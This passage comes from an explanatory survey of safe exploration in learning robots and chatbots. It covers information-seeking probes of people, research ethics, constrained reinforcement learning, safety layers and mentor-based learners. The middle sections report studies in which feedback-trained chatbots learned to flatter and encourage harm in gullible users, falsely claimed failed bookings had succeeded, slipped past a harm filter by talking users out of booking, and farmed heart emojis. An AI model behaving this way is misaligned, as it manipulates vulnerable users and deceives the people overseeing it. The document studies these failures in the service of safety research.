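Both methods make pure noise less attractive to the robot, but it can still learn something from people's reactions. Suppose, more realistically, that a jumpy person flinches nine times in ten and a calm one only once in ten. The robot can now expect to learn 0.53 bits from its first lunge. If the person flinches, the robot becomes 90% sure that she is jumpy and can expect 0.21 bits from a second lunge. If she flinches again, it can expect only 0.03 bits from a third, less than from the block, so it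 goes back to the block after startling her twice.

But if she flinches the first time and not the second, the robot's beliefs return to 50–50 and the next lunge is worth 0.53 bits again. Inconsistent people therefore get startled more, as do new visitors. Someone who has been startled several times may also start reacting differently, which gives the robot something new to learn. The objection is correct that the robot eventually loses interest in any one stable trait, but people still have to go through the first few trials. Filtering out noise may even make things slightly worse for them, because it steers the robot away from static and towards things that are both uncertain and learnable.

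### Robots that researchers built to probe people

Researchers have deliberately built machines that treat people as objects of study. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated self-driving car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. The car could nudge into the driver's lane, brake in front of her or inch into a junction. Its reward at each step was

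H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal.

Here b_t is the car's belief about the driver at time t, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms therefore reward a drop in uncertainty. The last term is the car's ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and the researchers chose its weight λ by experiment.

Eight licensed drivers, aged 21 to 26, used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional driving simulator. In some runs they watched the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The probing car distinguished attentive from distracted driving more accurately than a version that only observed. When the driver seemed distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less or backed away from the junction.

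That restraint came from the driving term. A car seeking only information gain would choose the manoeuvre that makes attentive and distracted drivers react most differently, and braking in front of someone who may be looking at a phone does that very well. The car also has to begin the test before it knows whether the driver behind is attentive. Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and warned that a cautious driver might become more aggressive in response. They called safe exploration crucial for future work.

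Later projects have kept the basic idea. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports gains over passive learning in a driving simulation, and proposes that the car should next learn how people adapt to it. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) uses information gain to infer another driver's preferences during lane changes. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) adds a limit on conditional value at risk, the average loss across the worst few per cent of outcomes, so the car may probe only while that average stays tolerable. A limit seems safer than a weight like λ, because the car may not exceed it however much information it would gain, but the protection still depends on how well the car estimates those losses.

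Qureshi and colleagues placed a real robot among members of the public. Pepper, a humanoid with a wheeled base, spent about four hours a day for 14 days in places such as a cafeteria and a department reception. It could wait, look towards someone, wave or offer a handshake. The researchers planned to reduce the share of random actions steadily from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps, but slow internet connections limited the robot to 13,938. If the share fell as planned with each step, more than half of the robot's choices were still random on the last day.

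In that first experiment, Pepper earned reward for successful handshakes. Qureshi and colleagues then used the stored interactions to train a new policy with a different reward. A second network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow each action. The policy earned a point when all three predictions were right, which is nearly the reverse of rewarding surprise. In a 600-step test in a public place, the new policy earned 66 points, compared with 17 for random actions.

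When the penalty for wrong predictions was high, the robot mostly waited, because waving and offering its hand made people harder to predict. A robot rewarded for predicting people correctly may therefore leave them alone, but it would then be useless. This experiment was mild because the robot had only a few actions to choose from. The riskiest was the handshake, in which the robot closed its hand on whatever had touched it, "hopefully the person's hand".

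### Learning to manipulate the people who give the reward

A robot whose reward depends on a person's reactions will learn about that person whenever doing so raises the reward. The clearest evidence comes from chatbots, which can learn from feedback in the same way.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a chatbot that started as a small Meta language model with existing safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising. They used four kinds of conversation, divided into 28 narrower situations.

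In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When users asked for advice about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme. In the booking task, the chatbot learned to claim that a ticket purchase had succeeded when it had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

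The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

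A calculation with made-up numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose honest advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gullible ones, while flattery pleases 60% of ordinary users and 90% of gullible ones. If 2% of users are gullible, being honest with everyone earns a thumbs-up 78.8% of the time, and flattering everyone earns one 60.6% of the time. Flattering only the gullible users raises the figure to 80.2%. The improvement is tiny, but nothing in the reward discourages it, because ratings from other users stay the same.

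Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this, with only partial success. They added conversations from safety datasets, which made up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also used a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training. That stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed little change. In the experiment with 2% of users, the scores were no different from the original model's.

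All of these users were simulated, and the authors admit that one of their four set-ups was unrealistic. The experiment shows that ordinary feedback training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real people would reward it.

A follow-up suggests that hiding users' wishes from the model changes who gets hurt. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, also trained a language model on simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers, the model judged three to four percentage points more of the posters whom readers had blamed to be not at fault.

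The model cleared blamed posters who explicitly asked for honesty 11 percentage points more often than the original model did, nearly the same increase as the 13 points for those who made no request. It could still distinguish the two kinds of post, but it had become more likely to side with any poster. When Zhang and colleagues stated during training what each user wanted, the model mainly favored those who wanted validation, and sided with them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault.

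If a home robot knows its owner well, it can learn her particular weaknesses, but if it doesn't, one household's taste for flattery could affect how it treats other households.

Companies have seen milder versions of the problem with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that people attached to its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect them. This is far less harmful than encouraging drug use, but the model learned to do it in the same way.

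ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic after an update in April 2025. OpenAI later said that the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users may also reward flattery without noticing a problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. The full path from flattery to dependence to manipulation is still a hypothesis. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes such a path for chatbots but says that the studies it cites do not establish all of it.

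### Experiments that run themselves

Companies experimented on their users long before chatbots. In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed how many cheerful and gloomy posts hundreds of thousands of people saw, to find out whether those people would then write more cheerful or gloomy posts themselves. The "emotional contagion" study caused an outcry, largely because Facebook had not asked users for their consent.

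A human team designed that study, and it had a beginning and an end. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) were concerned with software that continuously designs and runs its own experiments. One common type is the bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. *Machine learning methods re-engineer how we design* describes a version that works in batches and assigns treatments without a person deciding who gets which. If the algorithm estimates that a treatment has a 30% chance of being the best, it gives that treatment to the next person with 30% probability. It then uses the person's response to update the estimate.

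A conventional test may keep giving half its participants the worse treatment until the end. A bandit algorithm reduces this harm by moving people to the better treatment as evidence arrives. But it can also go on experimenting indefinitely, and the people it still uses for exploration get a treatment that is probably worse, given the evidence so far. A navigation app, for instance, might send a few drivers down an untested road to improve its advice to everyone else.

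Bird and colleagues argued that such systems deserved more attention because they were reaching services that large populations depend on, including transport and healthcare. They asked how to design these experiments, how the experiments affect users and why some common safeguards don't fix the problems. In their presentation, they set out three principles: protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk and share the risk fairly. The app would share risk unfairly, for example, if it always tried untested roads on the same neighbourhood.

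### Research ethics and the learning loop

These principles come from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. It calls them respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In *Ethical principles for trial design*, Collins introduces them with the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, in which researchers denied almost 400 African American men safe and effective treatment for almost 40 years. He also mentions the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted the principles to digital research.

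The table compares four usual demands of research ethics with a learning loop to which nobody has added safeguards.

| Demand | In a medical trial | In a bare learning loop |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | People hear about the risks, agree beforehand and may leave | No step asks anyone |
| Minimised risk | Researchers look for the least harmful way to answer the question | Harm counts only if the designer included it in the reward or the rules |
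| Independent review | A committee outside the team examines the plan first | The policy picks each action, and no outsider sees it beforehand |
| Stopping rule | Researchers stop early if the harm passes a set limit | An episode ends on success or a timer, and training often ends when reward stops rising |

Informed consent is especially hard to obtain when a robot is unconstrained. The robot chooses each trial based on the result of the last one, so nobody can tell people in advance what they would be agreeing to. They could reasonably agree to a robot that may only wave or offer its hand. A short list of permitted actions reduces the risk and also gives people something definite to accept or refuse. It would still not solve the problem of consent for children, visitors and patients with dementia, who may be in the room without being able to agree or without having been asked.

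The chatbot experiments also show why reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. Williams and colleagues trained until user satisfaction levelled off, and harmful behaviour increased during that training. That was acceptable with simulated users, because they had set out to study harm. With real patients, a monitor who tracked harm separately would have had reason to stop after a few rounds. The model that screened out harmful conversations was a crude form of independent review, and in the booking task the chatbot learned a subtler tactic that the screening missed.

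It seems sensible to require little formality before a robot tries a wave, and much more before it tries anything that could hurt or frighten someone. One could object that this standard is still too high, since people try jokes on new colleagues without a committee's approval. But a person can usually see when a joke has hurt someone, and has their own reasons to stop. A robot can't detect the hurt and has no reason to stop unless its designers provide for both, and a company can run the same trial on thousands of people at once.

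Traditional research rules may not be enough for AI. *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the Belmont principles need updating and expanding. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) considers trials outside the laboratory, such as those of self-driving cars. The issues include unequal treatment and regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a test site because its rules are loose. Pedestrians who cross the road in front of a test car have also usually not given formal consent.

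### Unprompted experiments on people

It is unclear whether any robot has started experimenting on people without being set up to do so by its designers. Pepper and the simulated car don't count, because researchers chose people as the subject and designed the list of actions or the reward for that purpose. The chatbots come closer, because they learned to look for gullible users without being told to. But they learned this from users whom the researchers had created to reward it, and no robot was involved.

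Robots have probably had few opportunities to experiment on people, since few robots explore freely near them. A case could also have gone unnoticed, because a tug meant to test a worker's response would feel the same to her as one caused by a badly adjusted gripper. An investigator could tell the difference only if the robot had logged its predictions before the tug and the reward it received afterwards for gaining information.

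## Limits built into the learning algorithm

Engineers can also change how a robot learns so that it avoids harmful trials, including those that no fence or speed cap would stop. The mildest change is to add a penalty. Suppose the widget arm's designer subtracts p points whenever the arm hits a colleague's hand. As before, the direct path across the bench earns 6 points and the detour earns 5. If a hand is in the way with probability q, the direct path earns 6 − pq on average, so the arm learns to take the detour only if p is greater than 1/q. If the hand is always there, a penalty of 2 points is enough. If it is there once in a hundred reaches, the penalty must exceed 100 points, and if it is there once in ten thousand, 10,000 points.

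The designer rarely knows q. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns the unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Even a well-chosen penalty shapes only the finished policy and doesn't ensure safety during training.

### Limits on average harm

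Ray and colleagues recommend keeping harm out of the reward altogether. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot receives a cost c at each step as well as a reward r, and the designer sets a limit d on the cost:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

E means the average over all the episodes a policy could produce. The constraint rules out any policy whose average cost exceeds d, however much reward it earns. The same cost function may also work for different jobs, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

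A common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which uses a penalty but adjusts it during training. The learner maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d),

and the algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the average is below. For the widget arm, λ would rise until the direct path stopped paying, so the designer would not need to know q. But λ rises only because the arm keeps hitting people.

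A limit on the average also permits injuries after training. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in which the arm presses on someone counts as 1, and the limit d is 25. A policy that presses on someone for 25 steps in every episode meets the limit exactly. So does a policy that presses on someone for all 1,000 steps of one episode in every 40 and touches nobody in the other 39, because 1,000/40 = 25.

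A much lower limit has the same problem. If each injury counts as 1 and d is 0.001, the robot is allowed to injure someone once in a thousand episodes. At the pace of FIND, the robot arm that chose its own practice, this limit would allow about 1.8 injuries a day. Setting d to zero would rule out injuries, but a learner that can't yet predict what its actions will do couldn't be sure that any action was allowed.

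Designers can set a stricter limit than one on average cost. They can cap the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount, or cap the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. Over the worst 2.5% of episodes, the policy that touches someone briefly every time averages 25, while the policy that presses on someone throughout every fortieth episode averages 1,000. Designers can also set a limit for each situation, so that a long stretch of safe behavior can't offset a moment of danger.

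### What Safety Gym measured in 2019

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare constrained learners. Its three simulated robots are a simple one that slides and turns on a flat surface, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. The robots had to reach a target, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe contact counted as one violation, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

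The table shows average results over 18 test environments, as a percentage of the result for PPO, which ignored the cost. CPO is a 2017 algorithm that recalculates its penalty at every update to keep the policy within the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 24% | 3% | 25% |
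| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian method nearly met the limit but lost three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but failed to meet the limit in almost every environment, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. With the four-legged robot, PPO with the Lagrangian method earned almost no reward, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk well.

The simple robot and the car each trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A training run that averaged exactly the limit would have included 250,000 unsafe steps, which is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a room with people. Ray and colleagues wrote that learners of this type "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", because they keep no store of past experience. They suggested that learners with a memory or a predictive model would be better,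 and the most recent methods have largely followed that suggestion.

### Checking every action

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues aimed for no safety violations at any step, including during learning. Between the policy and the motors they placed a "safety layer", a type of safety filter that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous.

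The layer needs a safety signal, a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit C. Dalal and colleagues give the example of the temperature in a data centre. Let z be the signal's present value and g a list of how strongly it responds to each motor command. A small neural network estimates g from the robot's situation. The layer predicts that an action a will change the signal to

z + g·a,

where g·a means multiplying each command by its sensitivity and adding the results. This is a linear approximation, which is often accurate over one short step. If the policy proposes an action μ that would break the limit, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that wouldn't:

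a* = μ − κg, where κ = (z + g·μ − C) / (g·g).

If κ comes out negative, the proposed action is already within the limit and the layer leaves it alone.

Suppose the widget arm's gripper reaches 45 cm towards the next workplace and must not go past 50 cm. A full shoulder command would move it 4 cm further and a full elbow command 3 cm. The policy outputs both commands, which together would take the gripper to 52 cm. Then κ = 2/(4² + 3²) = 0.08, and the layer reduces the shoulder command from 1 to 1 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.68 and the elbow command from 1 to 1 − 0.08 × 3 = 0.76. The gripper moves 2.72 + 2.28 = 5 cm and stops at the 50 cm limit.

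This formula assumes that the action risks breaking only one limit at a time. A robot arm with a person on each side might need a slower calculation that handles several limits together.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a permitted area. They set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to allow for momentum. They ran each task ten times and counted no violations with the layer. When they used penalties instead, a significant share of episodes ended in violations, whatever margin they chose around the boundary. The layer also made learning faster, because the learner no longer wasted episodes by crossing the boundary.

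But the count of zero excludes the episodes from which the layer learned its sensitivities. For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode early if it broke a limit. They expected operators of real machines to use existing records instead, but they also found that the data had to be exploratory. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the layer protected less well. A safety layer trained on records of an arm that has only moved carefully might therefore work poorly.

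The method also depends on the robot being able to avoid danger within a step or so. A humanoid that has already started to fall may have no safe action left.

### Exploring only where the robot can get back

A robot can avoid some of these dead ends by exploring only where it can probably return to a known safe state. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 algorithms work this way. In a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, the robot learns a second policy that resets it to the start, and it abandons an attempt when it predicts that a reset would fail.

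Ray and colleagues consider this a flawed general definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A cooking robot limited to reversible actions could never crack an egg. The definition also permits some harmful actions, since an arm that has just hit someone's hand can usually return to its starting position.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, add a separate measure of danger to the requirement to return. Their robot explores surroundings where some states are dangerous but it doesn't know which. Each state x has a danger level q(x), and the state is unsafe if q(x) exceeds a known threshold. The robot adds a state to its safe set only if

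- the danger level there is below the threshold,
- it can get back to where it started without passing through an unsafe state, and
- it can reach the state from its present safe set without risking an unsafe state on the way.

The robot learns q by measuring it as it goes, and it needs some way to estimate q in places it hasn't visited. Shinde and colleagues assume that the danger level changes smoothly, so that similar states have similar levels:

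|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

Suppose a robot is pushing an unfamiliar jar along a pantry shelf, q is the jar's tilt, and the threshold is 20 degrees. If the tilt is now 8 degrees and can change by at most 4 degrees per centimetre, the robot can push the jar up to (20 − 8)/4 = 3 cm before it has to measure again. The actual method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates q and how uncertain that estimate is.

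The main advance over earlier methods of this kind is that the robot accounts for chance. A push might move the jar 2 cm or 5 cm, depending on the surface, and the robot has to consider both results before it pushes.

The method requires designers to supply a lot of prior knowledge: the threshold, a limit on how quickly danger can change, the probability of each result of an action, and a starting area in which the robot always has a safe action. Shinde and colleagues tested the method in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm handling unknown objects. They consider avoiding breakages and spills that could endanger people nearby to be part of safety for household robots. A person reaching into the pantry would be a harder case, because the robot would also need reliable probabilities for how that person will move.

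### Handing control to a recovery policy

Another approach lets the robot explore until it gets near danger, then hands control to a separate recovery policy. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train legged robots with fewer falls. Engineers define a safe region by the height and tilt of the robot's body. The main policy acts inside the region, and the recovery policy takes over outside it and tries to stand the robot up. The region starts small and grows during training.

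The handover creates a problem for learning. Suppose the main policy tips the robot forward, the recovery policy saves it and the episode ends with a high reward. An algorithm that treats every action as the main policy's own will learn the wrong lesson. SafeExplorer uses only the steps that the main policy controlled. It changes the policy in the direction

E[ (Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)) × R ],

where the sum covers only the steps inside the safe region. Each term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change to the network's settings that would make action a_t more likely in situation s_t. R is the total reward for the whole episode, including what happened after a handover, so the main policy still learns from the consequences of needing rescue. SafeExplorer also trains the main policy to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from rescues that worked.

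Daneshmand and colleagues ran SafeExplorer ten times on each of three simulated robots. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 for a flat two-legged runner, 43 for a four-legged "ant" and 21 for a model of Unitree's Go1 robot dog, and it matched or exceeded PPO's reward. The ant's recovery policy was weak, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached the target reward in all ten ant runs, while none of the five comparison methods reached it in any run.

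These are large improvements for anyone who has to pay for repairs, but if ordinary training caused 2,100 falls, a reduction by a factor of 21 would still leave 100. The improvements also depend on a recovery controller that already works, which the comparison takes as given, and on a safe region that engineers have to set by hand. The paper doesn't claim that the method is ready for real machines, and it acknowledges that nobody can guarantee safety at every step without prior knowledge of how the robot moves.

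The recovery policy can itself endanger bystanders, because a robot that makes sudden, forceful movements to protect itself from falls could injure the person next to it. In these experiments, the policy's training goal was to stand up and stay stable, which is close to the goal that Eren Chen blamed for the Unitree humanoid's kick.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a complete policy that does the task slowly but safely. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy take over from the cautious one wherever it can show that there is enough room in the cost limit. It keeps a running total of the cost so far in the episode. Before each new action, it also predicts the further cost if the robot took that action and then switched to the cautious policy for good. The action goes ahead only if

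cost so far + predicted further cost + allowance for uncertainty < d,

leaving aside the usual discount for later costs.

Suppose d is 25 and the robot has already used 12. If the prediction is 9 and the allowance is 6, the total is 27, which exceeds d, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the robot can predict its own movements better, and the allowance might fall to 2. The total would then be 23, and the robot could try the same action.

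The new policy does its riskier exploration in a learned model of the robot and its surroundings. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner then gets a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned. Training therefore favours behaviour that is safe and earns more than the cautious policy would.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average cost over all of training. However, the limit applies only to the expected cost of an episode, so it can still allow a rare serious accident. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

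Researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that chose its actions 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER's cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit.

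*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertainty by drawing many plausible models of how the robot moves. A policy may run only if every model predicts a danger score below the limit minus a small margin. Suppose the limit is 10, the margin is 1 and five models predict scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12. The method rejects the policy because the fifth score is above 9, even though the average is only 5.6.

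The method, SBSRL, also sets a minimum amount of expected new information for each episode, rather than rewarding the robot for new information as a curiosity reward does. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this minimum, the robot does no extra exploring. Exploration ends once no safe policy is expected to meet it. Vignola and colleagues prove that this stopping rule, which an unconstrained learner lacks, takes effect after a finite number of episodes.

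The robot may then miss the best behaviour, because the proof covers only policies it can reach from its starting policy through a series of small, safe changes. It may never find a better way of doing the task if it would have to try an unsafe one first. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a robot working near people.

Vignola and colleagues also used a race car and tyres, with three training runs and a model already trained on recorded drives. The car improved on its starting policy and kept within the limit. A version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher penalties. But the safety proof applies to Gaussian process models, and the car used a set of neural networks. The proof can also require very many sampled models, though the researchers found that far fewer worked in practice.

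The two car experiments come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so they are not fully independent evidence.

| Method | What designers need beforehand | What counted as harm | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | A safe starting area, a danger threshold, a limit on how fast danger changes, the probabilities of each action's results | A danger level above the threshold | Simulation, and demonstrations on a real arm |
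| SafeExplorer | A working recovery controller and a hand-set safe region | Falls | Simulation only |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates | Mainly collisions with obstacles, and joint limits in some simulations | Simulation and a real race car |
| SBSRL | A model with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that is safe for every model within that error | On the car, energy lost in collisions | Simulation and a real race car |

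These tests show that a robot can learn on real hardware without exceeding a cost limit, which Safety Gym's algorithms struggled to do even in simulation. They give little evidence of how well the methods would protect a person, who, unlike a tyre, moves around and can be injured by a collision.

### Training in simulation

Training in simulation removes the danger to people during learning. A simulated arm can hit a simulated worker repeatedly as it learns, and engineers copy only the finished policy to the real robot, as Figure did with its walking humanoid.

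Some danger comes back because simulators are never exact. Suppose a wheeled home robot travels at 2 metres per second, and the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8. The robot's stopping distance is v²/(2 × 0.8 × 9.8), or about 26 cm, so it learns that it can safely start braking 30 cm from a person. On a polished floor with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 51 cm. If it starts braking at 30 cm, as it learned to, it will hit the person at about 1.3 metres per second.

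Engineers try to prepare for such differences by varying the simulator's friction, motor strength and other physical properties during training. This helps only if the variation covers the real conditions. Training a policy with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1, for example, would not cover the polished floor.

Wendl and colleagues treat the gap as a number, u, that designers have to supply. The real result of an action must lie within a distance u of the state the simulator predicts. The cautious policy has to meet the cost limit in every world that fits this description. If u is too small, the safety guarantee may fail, and if it is too large, there may be no policy that meets the limit.

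Wendl and colleagues tested their method, SOOPER, by changing the physics between training and use. In one simulated task, the cautious policy learned to drive a car in a simulator that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, then ran in one that modelled it. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks of this kind. In another test, it coped with random disturbances to its commands that were absent from the cautious policy's training.

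If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, a robot can learn to keep going when someone is in its way. People are harder to simulate than floors because an engineer can't represent everyone who might not step aside by varying a single number, such as friction.

### Harm has to be measurable beforehand

All these methods work better when the robot can measure danger before anyone gets hurt. For example, a designer could penalize the robot whenever its arm is within 20 cm of someone and moving faster than the contact limits allow. The algorithm could then learn from near misses, the safety layer could slow the arm, and the same measurements could trigger a recovery policy.

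Other kinds of harm may give no early signal. A grip that is harmless to one patient may break another's wrist, and the force sensor would give the same reading for both until the bone broke. A jar at the edge of a shelf may hardly tilt until it falls, which violates Shinde and colleagues' assumption that danger changes smoothly. Fear and humiliation may produce no reading that the robot can recognise. If the only available cost is the injury itself, a robot trained with a limit on average cost has to learn from injuries, and a safety layer has nothing to extrapolate from.

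Distance is also a poor measure for robots that must touch people to do their job. A home-care robot can't treat every contact as a violation, so its designers would have to specify which contacts are harmful, for which people and in which circumstances.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that constrained learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that algorithms which learn rewards from human judgements could learn costs in the same way, and they expect a cost to be easier to transfer between tasks. Learning costs from human judgements could help with harms that people can recognise more easily than define. But to prevent the first injury, somebody would have to judge the action before the robot carried it out.

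## Human teachers, requests for help and written rules

People already know much about what causes harm, and without their help a robot would have to learn it by causing harm. They can pass on this knowledge by acting in the robot's place, answering its questions, blocking its mistakes or writing down rules.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that a learner that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed a learner called Mentee that never experiments by itself. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to earn the most reward or lets a mentor pick the action instead. The mentor could be a person or an older system that people already trust. It needn't be an expert, so a carer who lifts patients safely but slowly would be good enough.

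Mentee holds beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves, and it updates both when it watches the mentor act. Before each step it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. It measures this by expected information gain, as in the drawer example. The probability of handing over is

β = Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) · V_{m,k}}.

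Here m is the length of the hand-over and k runs from 0 to m − 1. V_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The designer sets the constant η. Counting estimates from a few steps back makes the mentor more likely to stay in control for m steps in a row.

The formula is simpler if Mentee expects to gain the same number of bits per step however long the mentor stays. Then β is η times that number, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.1, a robot that expects 2 bits per step hands over to the mentor 20% of the time, and one that expects 0.1 bits does so 1% of the time.

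Cohen and colleagues prove that β shrinks to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, and if it kept handing over at some fixed rate, the amount it learned would eventually exceed that uncertainty, which is impossible. They also prove that in the limit Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor. Once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's behaviour would earn, so it would notice if its own plans kept earning less and change them.

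Mentee ran in the same grid of traps as the three learners that try everything, with the randomly moving mentor who knew where the traps were. It began with 15¹⁰⁰ equally likely guesses about how the mentor chose its moves, because in each of the 100 squares the mentor might be choosing from any of 15 combinations of directions. On average, Mentee earned more than the three other learners and more than its mentor. It handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

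The result is encouraging, but the mentor knew the traps perfectly, so the test gives no evidence about a mentor who makes mistakes. The safety argument also covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it drew the wrong conclusion from what it had seen. Mentee's guarantee also does not account for past harm, and neither do the standards that the three other learners meet.

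### Counting the risk in every round

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, set a standard under which later success can't make up for past harm. In each round, the learner meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the learner copies them.

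The payoff μ_t is the chance of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, so a permanent injury counts. The learner tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds.

Averaging the payoffs would hide the danger, because a payoff of 0.9999 in every round gives a nearly perfect average, but the product over 10,000 rounds is only 0.37. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the mentor's product minus the learner's, and they want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

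The learner never observes its payoffs. This is realistic, because a robot that reaches past someone's hand finds out whether it hit the hand but not how likely a hit was. The learner therefore has to learn from the mentor's answers and needs a way to apply them to new situations. The paper assumes that if the learner copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

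Even with this assumption, the general result is that the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks towards zero. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have prevented.

The proof constructs a world in which the mentor's answers have no pattern. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is split into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If L is 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance that nothing has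 gone wrong is about 1 in 77,000.

### When the robot can stop asking

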